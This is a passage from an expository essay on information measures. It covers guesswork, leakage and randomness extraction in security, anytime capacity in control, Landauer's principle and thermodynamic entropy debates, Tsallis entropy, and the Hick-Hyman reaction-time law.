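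In communication, long blocks brought the storage needed per symbol down to the entropy, but they do not do the same for guessing. Christiansen, Duffy and colleagues (2013), in *Brute force searching, the typical set and Guesswork*, distinguish two averages for a long string of independent symbols. The average logarithm of the number of guesses grows at the rate of the Shannon entropy, while the logarithm of the average number grows at the rate of the entropy of order 1/2, however long the string is.

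For the coin that lands heads one time in ten, the Shannon entropy is 0.469 bit and the entropy of order 1/2 is 0.678 bit. Guessing a run of 1,000 tosses therefore usually takes about 2^469 guesses, but the average is about 2^678. Most of that average comes from runs with about 250 heads. They occur with a probability of only about 2^-133, but the attacker needs about 2^811 guesses to reach them, so they add about 2^678 guesses to the average. Such runs hardly matter in compression, because each takes only about 1,000 digits to encode.

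Christiansen and colleagues also warn against treating the typical sequences as equally likely, which they say is tempting when analysing ciphers. The sequences' probabilities are close when measured in bits per symbol, but the small differences add up over a long sequence. For a source that produces one symbol 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the typical-set width used in their plots, their formulas imply that assuming equal probabilities overstates the average number of guesses by a factor of about three million at 1,000 symbols.

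### Measuring a leak

Programs often have to reveal something about a secret. For example, a password checker that rejects a guess reveals that the password is something else. Security researchers want to measure how much a program leaks, and by 2009 many had settled on the mutual information between the secret and the output. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) showed that this measure can rate the leakier of two programs as the safer one.

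Suppose two programs handle a secret of 128 random bits. The first prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the last 17 bits. The first program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the second program's output can guess the secret in one try with probability only 2^-111. Yet by mutual information the second program leaks slightly more, 17 bits against 16.2.

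Smith proposed measuring the leak by the fall in min-entropy instead. He calculated the remaining min-entropy from the attacker's average chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. That chance is about 1/8 after the first program, which leaves 3 of the original 128 bits, so the leak is 125 bits. The leak from the second program is still 17 bits. This corrects the ranking, and the remaining min-entropy translates directly into the probability that the attacker guesses correctly.

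But Smith doubted that a single number could describe every threat. A third program, which always prints all but the last three bits of the secret, also leaks 125 bits by his measure. If the attacker has eight guesses, the third program is worse than the first, because eight guesses are certain to succeed. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first may be worse, because the attacker can tell when the output is the whole secret and guess only then.

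Smith's measure can also fail to show how much an attacker learns from repeated queries. Suppose one program tests whether the secret equals a number the attacker chooses, and another tests whether the secret is at least as large as that number. Each leaks 1 bit by his measure, since a single answer doubles the chance of guessing correctly. However, 128 well-chosen size comparisons identify the secret, while 128 equality tests usually rule out only 128 values. Mutual information distinguishes the two programs, giving 1 bit for a comparison with the midpoint and almost nothing for an equality test.

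Each measure thus succeeds where the other fails, which helps explain the long-standing debate between their supporters that *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes. The choice between them depends on what the attacker can do. Researchers have since generalized Smith's measure by letting the analyst specify how much each possible guess is worth to the attacker.

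### Extracting uniform bits

Cryptographers often need fair random bits but have only an uneven source, such as the timing of keystrokes. They pass its output through a function that produces a shorter, more uniform string. In a perfectly uniform string of v bits, every value has probability 2^-v. The string the function produces from the source's most likely outcome is at least as probable as that outcome, so the number of perfectly uniform bits cannot exceed the source's min-entropy.

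The key with a default has 65 bits of Shannon entropy but yields only one fair bit, which is 0 for the default and 1 for any other key. It cannot yield two, because each of the four two-bit strings would need probability 1/4, and whichever string the default produced would have probability at least 1/2.

The limit is also nearly achievable. By the leftover hash lemma, a function picked at random from a suitable collection extracts m - 2 log(1/ε) bits from a source with min-entropy m, where ε is the permitted distance from uniformity (Barak, Dodis and colleagues, 2011, *Leftover Hash Lemma, Revisited*). A source with 128 bits of min-entropy thus yields 64 bits if ε is 2^-32. Picking the function requires some independent randomness, but the function can be revealed afterwards.

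If the manufacturer pools a million keys, the pool's most likely value is a million defaults in a row, so its min-entropy is still only a million bits, or one per key. But that value is so improbable that an engineer who tolerates a small risk of failure can ignore it. Smooth min-entropy makes this precise. *A Fully Quantum Asymptotic Equipartition Property* (2008) describes it as the min-entropy that remains after discarding the most probable events up to a total probability ε.

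With ε at one in a million, the discarded pools are those with more than about 502,400 defaults. Each remaining pool has a surprise of at least 64.7 million bits, so the engineer can extract nearly 65 bits per key. *Quantum Information Processing with Finite Resources* (2015) illustrates the same convergence for a source with a min-entropy of 0.32 bit and a Shannon entropy of 0.72 bit. As the number of repetitions rises from 50 to 2,500, the smooth entropies per repetition approach 0.72 bit. Shannon entropy is therefore the right measure for the pool, but not for a single device.

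### Control over an unreliable link

Capacity has a similar limitation when a controller depends on a noisy link. Suppose a machine drifts from its target, and its error doubles at every step unless corrected. Each step also adds a small random disturbance with an average of zero. A sensor sends the error to a controller in a packet of unlimited precision, but the link drops 30 per cent of packets. When a packet arrives, the controller cancels the error completely, leaving only the new disturbance.

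The link's capacity is infinite, because the digits of one real number can carry any amount of data, but the machine is still not stable in mean square. The error doubles at each step, which multiplies its square by 4, and 30 per cent of the time a dropped packet leaves it uncorrected. The mean squared error therefore grows by a factor of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 a step. If the error starts at zero, its mean square is about 45,000 times the variance of a single disturbance after 50 steps and 400 million times after 100. Better coding cannot help, because a dropped packet delivers no data.

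Most machines would have a small error at any given moment. The mean squared error grows because of rare runs of dropped packets. Twenty drops in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 billion, but they multiply the error by a million and its square by a trillion. The mean absolute error stays bounded because 2 × 0.3 is 0.6, which is less than 1. The same link is good enough if stability means a bounded mean absolute error, but not if it means a bounded mean squared error.

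Sahai and Mitter (2006), in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example of this kind in which the error grows by half at each step and the link drops half its packets on average. The link has infinite capacity, but the mean squared error again diverges, since 2.25 × 0.5 is more than 1. They then show that a line with a capacity of only 1 bit, which carries one binary digit a step without error, can control the same machine if no disturbance is larger than 1/2. The sensor sends the sign of the error, and the controller pushes by 3/2 in the opposite direction. An error between -2 and 2 then stays in that range forever.

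Delay is only part of the difficulty. Sahai and Mitter add a second observer that watches an already stable machine through a link that drops half of the packets. This observer can keep the mean squared error of its estimates bounded without delay. The observer's mistakes do not affect the machine, but a mistake by the controller becomes part of the next error and grows with it.

The controller needs a guarantee that becomes stricter as information ages, and Sahai and Mitter's anytime capacity provides one. A sender receives R new bits at every step, and the receiver keeps revising its estimates of all the bits so far. A code has reliability α if the probability of any mistake among the bits at least d steps old is at most a constant times 2^-αd. The anytime capacity C_any(α) is the highest rate, in the limit, at which a code can have reliability α. It is at most Shannon's capacity and at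 least the zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which a code can avoid errors altogether.

For a machine whose error grows by a factor λ at each step, the average of |error|^η can remain bounded only if

C_any(η log λ) ≥ log λ,

where the sender learns what the receiver got. Sahai and Mitter proved this, and also that enough anytime capacity allows stabilization, provided that the sensor has sufficient information about what the controller received.

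When the error doubles at each step, log λ is 1 bit per step. Keeping the mean absolute error bounded then requires reliability 1, and keeping the mean squared error bounded requires reliability 2. On the link that drops 30 per cent of packets, each packet has room for the entire history, so any packet that arrives supplies everything lost before it. Information is still missing after d steps only if d packets in a row fail, which has probability 0.3^d, or about 2^-1.74d. The anytime capacity is therefore infinite up to reliability 1.74 and zero beyond it. The link can keep the mean absolute error bounded but not the mean squared error, which agrees with the direct calculation.

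A single point on this curve is not enough for machines with several unstable parts, so Part II of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* introduces a region of rates, with a separate reliability target for each data stream.

### What Shannon's averages depend on

Entropy and capacity suit communication because designers can combine many independent symbols, and the resources they need grow in proportion to the number of digits. An attack on one device involves only one draw of the key, so there is nothing to combine, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Extraction from a single key must meet a worst-case requirement, which an average over other keys cannot satisfy. Deadlines create a similar problem in control, because a controller that waits for a long block lets the error double in the meantime.

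A long run of coin tosses contains many independent symbols, but each extra bit of surprise roughly doubles the work of guessing the run. The machine's mean squared error also grows exponentially with the length of a delay. Because both quantities grow exponentially, a rare event can dominate the average even when its probability falls exponentially.

Even in data compression, a Rényi entropy replaces Shannon's as the limit if the penalty for a codeword grows exponentially with its length. L. L. Campbell proved this in 1965, and Rubboli, Regula and colleagues (2026) recall his theorem in *Entropic measures of quantum information*. If each additional digit doubles the penalty, the Rényi entropy has order 1/2, as in guessing.

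### Whether a family of measures is enough

A defender of unification can reply that Shannon entropy, min-entropy and the entropy of order 1/2 belong to one family, the Rényi entropies. Rubboli and colleagues explain that min-entropy is the smallest surprise, Shannon entropy is the average surprise, and the Rényi entropies of all orders together determine the whole distribution of surprise.

The key with a default has an entropy of 128 bits at order 0, 127 at order 1/2, 65 at order 1, 2 at order 2 and 1 at infinite order. The uniform 65-bit key has 65 bits at every order, so Shannon entropy, the order-1 measure, is the only member of the family that gives both keys the same value.

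The result that singles out the Rényi divergences has a counterpart for entropies. According to *A complete characterisation of conditional entropies* (2026), every additive measure that never decreases when the outcomes are randomly shuffled is a weighted average of Rényi entropies. An inequality proved for every order therefore holds for all of these weighted averages too, provided that averaging preserves it.

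The whole family of Rényi entropies can also settle a question that no single member can: whether many independent samples from one distribution can be turned into as many samples from another, using only random shuffling of the possible outcomes. Guillaume Aubrun and Ion Nechita proved that this is possible to any desired accuracy exactly when the first distribution's Rényi entropy is no greater than the second's at every order from 1 upwards. *Matrix majorization in large samples* (2023) gives a new proof of their theorem. The key with a default has more entropy than a uniform 64-bit key at order 1 and less at infinite order, so neither can be turned into the other.

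This unifies the mathematics, but it does not settle which measure to use. A single measure can rank any two keys, but a family of measures does so only if the keys' curves of entropy against order do not cross. If the curves cross, someone has to choose an order, and the choice depends on facts about the attacker that the key's probabilities do not include. Min-entropy is the relevant measure if the attacker has one guess, and the entropy of order 1/2 is relevant if the attacker will keep guessing until they find the key. Ecologists face the same choice when they compare habitats whose curves cross.

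The Rényi entropies do not completely cover the control problem either. Sahai and Mitter derive a lower bound on anytime capacity from Robert Gallager's results on how fast errors become rarer as blocks get longer, and Rubboli and colleagues trace those results to a Rényi version of mutual information. But a sender who learns what the receiver got can often achieve much higher anytime reliability, even on links where the same knowledge does not improve block codes.

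In quantum information theory, a physicist using the Rényi divergence has to choose a version as well as an order. Quantum states, unlike ordinary probability distributions, need not commute, and Rubboli and colleagues describe several quantum versions of the divergence that agree in the classical case. Two of them govern error rates in different quantum tasks.

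## Physics: whether thermodynamic and Shannon entropy are one quantity

Physicists were measuring entropy with thermometers and calorimeters long before Shannon defined his own entropy. If the two are the same quantity, a bit has a fixed value in joules per kelvin, and a physicist can test a statement about information by measuring heat.

### From heat to probabilities

In symbols, Clausius's definition is

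dS = dQ/T,

where dQ is a small amount of heat that a body absorbs reversibly and T is its absolute temperature. Suppose a mole of gas, about 6 × 10^23 molecules, slowly pushes back a piston at 300 K until its volume has doubled. It absorbs 1,729 joules of heat on the way, so its entropy rises by 1,729/300, or 5.76 joules per kelvin. In an irreversible process, the entropy rises by more than the heat divided by the temperature. If somebody pulls out a partition and the gas rushes into an empty space of equal size, it absorbs no heat at all. But it ends in the same state as before, so its entropy is again 5.76 joules per kelvin higher.

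Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, gives the same figure by counting. Doubling the volume gives each molecule twice as many possible positions, so W doubles once for every molecule. Each doubling raises S by k ln 2, which adds up to 5.76 joules per kelvin for a mole. Locating each molecule now takes, in effect, one more bit, which records whether it is in the left half or the right. One bit corresponds to k ln 2 of entropy, which *Combinatorial Information Theory* (Niven, 2007) gives as 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin.

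Boltzmann's count treats all W arrangements, or microstates, as equally likely. Josiah Willard Gibbs allowed them to have different probabilities and wrote

S = -k Σ p ln p.

Gibbs's entropy equals k ln 2 times Shannon's H in bits, because a natural logarithm is ln 2 times a logarithm to base 2. This holds for any distribution, as long as the probabilities in H are those of the body's microstates. The entropy of data on a disk is calculated from the probabilities of the messages instead. A terabyte of random data has an entropy of 8 × 10^12 bits, which converts to less than a ten-billionth of a joule per kelvin. A gram of water at room temperature has about 4 × 10^23 bits.

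Gibbs's entropy also equals Clausius's as long as the body stays in equilibrium. In equilibrium at temperature T, the probability p of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(-E/kT), so -k ln p is E/T plus a constant. When the body absorbs a little heat, states of higher energy become more probable. The changes in probability add up to zero, so the constant drops out and Gibbs's entropy changes by the added energy divided by T, which is how Clausius defined the change in entropy.

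Gibbs's and Clausius's entropies can differ when the gas rushes into empty space. If a physicist could track the exact probability distribution of the molecules during the expansion, Gibbs's entropy would not change, because the laws of motion neither merge nor split microstates. Clausius's entropy would still rise by 5.76 joules per kelvin. To make the two agree again, the physicist has to replace the exact distribution with one based only on the gas's new volume and energy.

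### Jaynes's derivation

In 1957 Edwin Jaynes proposed basing statistical mechanics on Shannon entropy. He argued that a physicist who knows only a few measured quantities should choose, among all the probability distributions that fit them, the one with the greatest Shannon entropy, because any other choice would mean assuming information the physicist does not have.

Suppose a small body has four states with energies of 0, 1, 2 and 2 units, and its average energy is 0.75 unit. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023) set out the general calculation for finding the distribution with the highest entropy in *Learn your entropy from informative data*. The solution always has the form e^(-θE), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here the average of 0.75 requires the probability to halve with each unit of energy, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the probabilities of Shannon's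 four-letter source. This distribution, p, has an entropy of 1.75 bits. Any other distribution q with the same average energy has an entropy of 1.75 bits minus the relative entropy D(q||p), so its entropy is lower.

Jaynes's method thus yields the equilibrium distribution of statistical physics, with θ equal to 1/kT, without using any facts about how molecules collide. The method also makes testable predictions. If the body's average energy is 0.75 unit at 300 K, the same formula gives an average of exactly 1 unit at 600 K, so a calorimeter should show that the body absorbs 0.25 unit as it warms.

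The method assumes a list of states that are equally likely when nothing else is known. If the physicist counted the two states of energy 2 as one, the answer would change. The method also assumes that the measured quantities are the relevant ones. When a prediction fails, physicists usually conclude that some other constraint matters, but the method cannot identify which one. It also doesn't determine how to combine several measurements of the same quantity. Somazzi and Garlaschelli point out that the rule of averaging them comes from a separate principle, maximum likelihood.

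Niven prefers to justify the maximization by counting arrangements, which doesn't refer to anyone's knowledge. If a thousand of these four-state bodies share 750 units of energy, about 2^1750 arrangements have the frequencies that Jaynes's method gives. Only about 2^1329 arrangements have the same total energy with no body in the state of energy 1. Nearly all arrangements with that total energy have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy ones.

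Jaynes accepted that if entropy describes what a physicist knows, two physicists could assign different entropies to the same gas. *What Is Entropy?* (Savitsky, 2024) retells his example of two kinds of argon that differ only in whether they dissolve in "whifnium", an element nobody has discovered yet. Before the discovery, a physicist who removes a partition between the two kinds sees no change and calculates no rise in entropy. After it, another physicist calculates a rise and can build a whifnium piston that extracts work from the mixing. Both are right about the work their own equipment can extract. Entropy therefore depends on which properties a physicist can control, but it is objective once those properties are specified.

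### The price of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information must release heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give a short derivation. A particle sits in one of two identical wells, the left one standing for 0 and the right one for 1, and both are equally likely. The memory's entropy is k ln 2. A reset moves the particle to the left well wherever it started, so the entropy drops to zero. By the second law the total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, and they do so by absorbing heat of at least

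kT ln 2.

At 300 K this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

The minimum energy needed to erase data depends on the data's entropy, not on the number of digits. A record of 1,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads one time in ten can be compressed to about 469 digits without losing information, so in principle the compression can use arbitrarily little energy. Erasing those digits then takes at least 469 times kT ln 2. An ideal procedure designed for fair coins would use 1,000 times kT ln 2 to erase the uncompressed record. The excess is 0.531 times kT ln 2 per toss, which corresponds to the relative entropy between the biased coin and a fair one, 0.531 bits. A code designed for a fair coin would waste the same number of bits per toss.

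An imperfect reset can take less energy. If it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 0.081 bit of uncertainty remains, and the minimum energy is 0.919 of that for a perfect reset. The minimum depends on the change in the memory's whole entropy, of which the stored bit is only a part, so uneven wells also change it. If the left well has four times as much room as the right, half of the resets to the left move the particle into the larger well, adding 2 bits of uncertainty about its exact position. That averages 1 bit per reset, which cancels the bit lost, so the minimum is zero. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with a bead in uneven wells.

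### The experiments

Bérut and colleagues published the first direct test in 2012. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres wide in water. A laser switching between two spots 10,000 times a second created two wells about a micrometre apart. At full power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT, which held the bead in one well for about 3,000 seconds on average. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the barrier was about 2.2 kT, moved the container so that the water's drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again.

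Bérut and colleagues calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and the force on it, because it was too small to measure with a thermometer. Slower erasures released less heat. Their fit, extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, gives 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT, although each average was uncertain by about 0.15 kT. The low barrier also let the bead escape in some runs, and it finished in the chosen well at most about 95 per cent of the time. The 0.72 kT figure uses only runs in which the bead was in the right well when the push ended. That selection is a weakness, but the average over all runs was also no lower than the minimum for their success rate. In one series with 80 per cent success, the heat was 0.26 kT and the minimum was 0.19 kT.

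Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. A camera located a fluorescent particle every ten milliseconds, and a computer applied voltages that imitated two wells with a barrier of 13 kT. The extrapolated work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the particle ended in either one at random. The number of possible states stayed at two, and the work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Erasure therefore takes work because it halves the number of possible states, and handling the particle adds almost none.

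The most precise of these tests replaces the particle with a tiny vibrating arm, or cantilever. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, erased the arm's bit 2,000 times without a failure. They measured 0.702 ± 0.006 kT for the stage that merges the wells and about zero for the stage that moves the arm back. Their extrapolation gives 0.695 ± 0.012 kT.

Erasing a bit faster takes more work. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, trained a neural network to find ways of erasing a cantilever's bit quickly with little work. For slow erasures, the extra work above kT ln 2 is inversely proportional to the time taken. When the erasure is faster than the cantilever can exchange heat with the air, squeezing two wells into one doubles the cantilever's temperature, and that step takes kT of work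 instead of kT ln 2.

In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit with 0.54 kT of work, 22 per cent below the bound, but this figure leaves out the work needed to erase the controller's memory. They made the controller wait until the cantilever had gone slightly past the midpoint before switching wells. Each delayed switch drew energy out of the cantilever and cooled it. To delay the switch, the controller has to store which well the cantilever came from. Dago and Bellon calculate that with a very long delay the measured work would be zero, while erasing the controller's own bit would take exactly kT ln 2.

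In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) tested a broader relation that does not involve erasing a bit. They separated two coupled clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms and treated one stretch of the resulting quantum field as the system and the rest as its environment. In theory, the system's entropy change plus the energy passed to the environment divided by kT should equal the sum of the changes in the mutual information between the two parts and the relative entropy between the environment and its equilibrium state. Their measurements of both sides of this equation agreed with the theory.

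*Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that the bit-erasure experiments leave out the work needed to control the wells, which it estimates at several kT or more. Jun and colleagues deliberately exclude the camera, computer and lighting because Landauer's principle concerns the work done on the particle and the heat it releases. The experiments therefore support the figure of kT ln 2 per bit for the particle, but they don't show that a complete device could erase a bit with that little work.

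### Whether the principle has been proved

Much of the philosophical dispute concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses its knowledge of molecules to defeat the second law. In the simplest version, a box contains one molecule, and the demon slides a partition into the middle. If the demon knows which side the molecule is on, it can let the molecule push the partition to the far wall and obtain kT ln 2 of work from the surrounding heat. Charles Bennett argued that the demon must erase its record of the molecule's position before it can repeat the process, and that erasing the record takes at least as much work as the demon gained.

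The philosophers John Earman and John Norton replied with a dilemma. If the demon is an ordinary physical system that obeys the second law, it must fail for that reason alone, and Landauer's principle is unnecessary. If nobody has established that the demon obeys the second law, a principle derived from that law cannot show that the demon fails. In a passage quoted in *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory*, they also accuse Bennett of taking account of thermal motion in the demon's memory but ignoring it in the sensor. *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, which defends the principle, treats the dilemma as the most serious objection to it. A defender can accept the dilemma and still use the principle to explain why the demon's unavoidable entropy increase comes from erasure instead of measurement.

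James Ladyman, Stuart Presnell, Anthony Short and Berry Groisman gave a more formal proof in 2007. They assumed that the second law holds on average and that certain processes, such as the expansion of a one-molecule gas, can be almost perfectly reversible. If erasing a bit took less energy than kT ln 2, a cycle like the demon's would turn heat into work indefinitely.

Norton disputed the second assumption. A one-molecule gas fluctuates as much as the process that is supposed to control it, so a nearly reversible process drifts back and forth and may never finish. Driving it so that it finishes reliably creates entropy. For the process to be twenty times as likely to be at its end as at its beginning, the entropy created must be k ln 20, or about 3k, which is more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. Landauer's bound could then be true but of no use to an engineer, because every molecular process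 would create far more entropy than the bound requires, whether or not it erased anything.

Ladyman and Katie Robertson answered in 2014 that Norton had not established such a general result, although they shared his concern about assuming negligible dissipation. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, offers a proof that avoids both disputed assumptions. He derives an average version of the second law from statistical mechanics, then shows that if a process takes n distinguishable states to the same final state, the dissipations δ satisfy

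Σ e^(-δ/k) ≤ 1.

For two states, both dissipations can be k ln 2, but if one is only 0.1k, the other must be at least 2.35k. Myrvold agrees with Norton that the result would be useless if every process were far from reversible, but he denies that fluctuations rule out nearly reversible processes. He defines reversibility by the average heat over many runs, which can be as close to the ideal as one likes even when single runs fluctuate widely.

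Myrvold's proof answers the circularity objection better than the earlier proof, though it still assumes that the heat reservoirs begin in equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory. Jun and colleagues' control run also counts against the strongest version of the fluctuation argument, at least for the particle itself. Norton's argument is stronger when applied to the complete apparatus, and no experiment described here measured the total dissipation.

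A different challenge is that thermodynamic entropy can be defined without probabilities. In 1999 Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason based it on which changes are possible. In their account, one equilibrium state can lead to another if some process turns the first into the second and the only other effect is that a weight has risen or fallen. From axioms about this relation, including that at least one of any two comparable states can lead to the other, they prove that there is an entropy that never falls in such a process. One could measure the entropy of a kilogram of lukewarm water by finding the largest share of steam in a kilogram of ice and steam that such a process can still turn into the water.

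Lieb and Yngvason's entropy therefore describes which changes are possible, and its definition requires no atoms, messages or observers. This is a strong case against the view that thermodynamic entropy is by definition a lack of information, but it does not show that the two have different values. Their theorem also states that the entropy is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point, so Gibbs's entropy must agree with it wherever the two put large bodies in the same order and add up in the same way. The axioms describe bodies that can be divided and scaled, unlike a bead in one of two wells, whose entropy is hard to specify without probabilities.

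### A family of second laws for small systems

For a body in contact with a heat bath, physicists usually state the second law in terms of free energy, the average energy minus T times the entropy. Free energy cannot rise unless something does work on the body. It can also be written in terms of an information measure, as its equilibrium value plus kT times the relative entropy, in natural logarithms, between the body's actual distribution q and its equilibrium distribution p.

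Fernando Brandão and colleagues found that one such law is not enough for a single small quantum system. Their paper appeared in 2015, after a preprint, *The second laws of quantum thermodynamics* (2013). They replace relative entropy with the Rényi divergences and obtain a free energy for every order t,

F_t = kT R_t(q||p) - kT ln Z,

where -kT ln Z is the equilibrium value. *Geometric and information-theoretic aspects of quantum thermodynamics* (2024) gives the rule for systems whose states are not superpositions of different energies. A change is possible if none of these free energies rises, at any order from 0 upwards. The experimenter may use a catalyst, an extra system that helps the change along and ends as it began.

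A particle with four states of equal energy shows why the extra laws matter. Its equilibrium distribution is uniform, so the laws require that no Rényi entropy falls. Suppose its probabilities are to change from 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to 0.51 for the first state and about 0.163 for each of the others. Shannon entropy would rise from 1.75 to 1.78 bits, so the ordinary second law allows the change. But min-entropy, which is a Rényi entropy, would fall from 1 bit to 0.97. The change is impossible without work, because mixing states of equal energy cannot raise the largest probability.

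The familiar law is the member of order 1, and *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2015) notes that it is the only one that remains for macroscopic collections. This is because rare exceptions can be ignored, as they can in the pool of a million keys. Shannon's formula therefore has a special place in the thermodynamics of large bodies, but not in that of a single particle.

Even the family of laws depends on how strictly the experimenter must return the catalyst to its original state, as Brandão and colleagues show. If it only has to come back arbitrarily close to that state, with no limit on its size, every change becomes possible, because a large enough catalyst can supply whatever the change needs and hardly differ afterwards.

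### Tsallis entropy and correlated systems

In 1988 the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed a different replacement for Shannon's formula,

S_q = (1 - Σ p^q)/(q - 1),

which approaches Shannon entropy, in natural logarithms, as q approaches 1. For other values of q it does not add up over independent systems. With q = 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.5 and two fair coins have 0.75. Its supporters regard this as an advantage for systems with long-range forces or correlations, such as a cluster of stars, whose parts never become independent. Maximizing S_q can also produce distributions with long tails that follow a power law, while maximizing Shannon entropy under a fixed average energy gives an exponential. Niven counted more than 1,000 journal articles on the subject by 2007.

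Steve Pressé and colleagues objected in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* (2013) that the method introduces correlations the data don't support. They relied on axioms that John Shore and Rodney Johnson published in 1980 for drawing consistent conclusions from limited data. One axiom requires multiplying the probabilities of two systems when the data give no evidence that they are connected.

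Suppose a physicist knows only that each of two atoms is excited with probability 0.3. Maximizing Shannon entropy gives a probability of 0.09 that both are excited, which is 0.3 × 0.3. Maximizing Tsallis entropy with q = 2 gives 0.05. If the physicist learned that the first atom is excited, they would have to lower the probability for the second from 0.3 to about 0.17, although nothing in the data links the two. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) notes that researchers usually fit q to the same data, so the data used to test the starting assumptions also help set them.

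Tsallis answered that his entropy is meant for strongly correlated systems, which lie outside Shore and Johnson's assumptions. In their *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment* (2015), Pressé and colleagues point to the standard model of a magnet, whose atoms influence their neighbours. Physicists describe those correlations with Shannon's formula by including them in the constraints. Power laws do not require a new entropy either, because maximizing Shannon entropy gives a power law when the average of a quantity's logarithm is fixed instead of the average of the quantity itself. *A maximum entropy framework for non-exponential distributions* (2015) develops this approach, which changes the energy-like term and keeps the entropy.

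The objection also has a gap, which Jos Uffink, and later Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel, found in Shore and Johnson's proof. The proof assumes that two systems are independent whenever the data about them are separate, but separate data do not establish independence. Somazzi and Garlaschelli explain that without this assumption the axioms allow any entropy that is an increasing function of (Σ p^q)^(1/(1-q)). These include the Tsallis and Rényi entropies.

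The choice of entropy for the two atoms depends on what the physicist assumes where the data give no information. Treating the atoms as independent is a reasonable default, and it favours Shannon entropy. A physicist who knows that they interact has a reason to drop that assumption, but choosing q = 2 requires a reason to expect the particular correlation it introduces, and a general appeal to long-range forces does not provide one. Somazzi and Garlaschelli propose a further axiom, that nobody should be able to infer q from a completely uniform distribution. Within the larger family, only the Rényi entropies satisfy it, because they give a uniform distribution the same value for every q. The Tsallis entropy of four equally likely outcomes, by contrast, is 0.75 when q is 2 and approaches 1.39 as q approaches 1.

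## Psychology: the use of information measures since the 1950s

In the early 1950s some psychologists thought they had found a way to convert bits into milliseconds for people, much as Boltzmann's constant converts bits into joules per kelvin in physics. Others used bits to measure how well people tell tones, tastes and colours apart. Miller (1956) explained the appeal of bits in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Psychologists had long used variance for such purposes, but the variance of a pitch and the variance of a salt concentration are in different units, whereas bits put both on one scale.

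### Reaction time

In 1952 William Hick, a psychologist at Cambridge, pointed out that reaction times measured by Julius Merkel in 1885 follow a logarithm. Merkel had shown people a numeral and timed how long they took to press the matching key. They took 187 milliseconds on average when only one numeral was possible, 316 with two, and 622 with ten. A person has to tell whether any signal has arrived as well as which of n signals it is, which makes n + 1 possibilities, or log₂(n + 1) bits. Dividing Merkel's averages by this number of bits gives about 180 to 200 milliseconds per bit throughout the range from one numeral to ten.

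Hick found the same pattern with ten lamps and ten keys, one for each finger. When the participant hurried and made mistakes, reaction time fell roughly in line with the information transmitted. Hick concluded that people gain information at a constant rate.

The signals in these experiments were all equally likely, so the results supported Ralph Hartley's older measure, the logarithm of the number of possibilities, as much as entropy. In 1953, Ray Hyman ran experiments that could distinguish between the two. Four people called out a name for whichever of up to eight lights came on. Hyman varied the entropy by changing the number of lights, by making some lights more frequent than others, and by making each light depend partly on the one before. With each method, average reaction time rose almost linearly with entropy. For one participant, it was about 200 milliseconds plus 150 milliseconds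 per bit. At that rate, the participant would take about 500 milliseconds to respond when four lights were equally frequent, and about 460 when they had the probabilities of Shannon's four-letter source. Psychologists call this relation the Hick-Hyman law.

The line fitted average response times better than it fitted response times to individual lights. In the four-letter example, the most common light has a surprise of 1 bit and the rarest has 3 bits, so the same rate would predict response times of 350 and 650 milliseconds. Hyman's participants responded more slowly to frequent lights, and faster to rare ones, than this kind of calculation predicts.

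Other experimenters soon found tasks in which the number of alternatives hardly affected reaction time. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people press down with whichever finger felt a vibration, and they were about as fast with eight possible fingers as with two. In the same year G. H. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades reported that one participant, after tens of thousands of practice responses, took no longer to choose among four signals than between two. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which people take the same time to start moving their eyes towards a target whether there is one possible target or several.

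The law therefore describes unpractised people well when the signals have no natural connection with the response. But the number of milliseconds per bit depends on the task and on practice, and can fall to zero, whereas Boltzmann's constant is the same for every gas. Experimenters have to measure this number again for each new task, so it can't serve as a general conversion factor between information and time.

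Hick's explanation of the law also has a gap. It treats a person as a communication channel working near its capacity. Laming, who had published a book on the information theory of reaction times in 1968, argues in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (2010) that this requires assumptions that don't match the experiments. Approaching capacity generally takes long blocks of signals, but in a reaction-time experiment the participant answers each signal as it comes. People would also find it hard to store a block. In one task Laming cites, lights come on one after another and the participant responds to an earlier light. Students were right 99 per cent of the time for one light back, but only 70 per cent for three.

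### Absolute judgement and memory span

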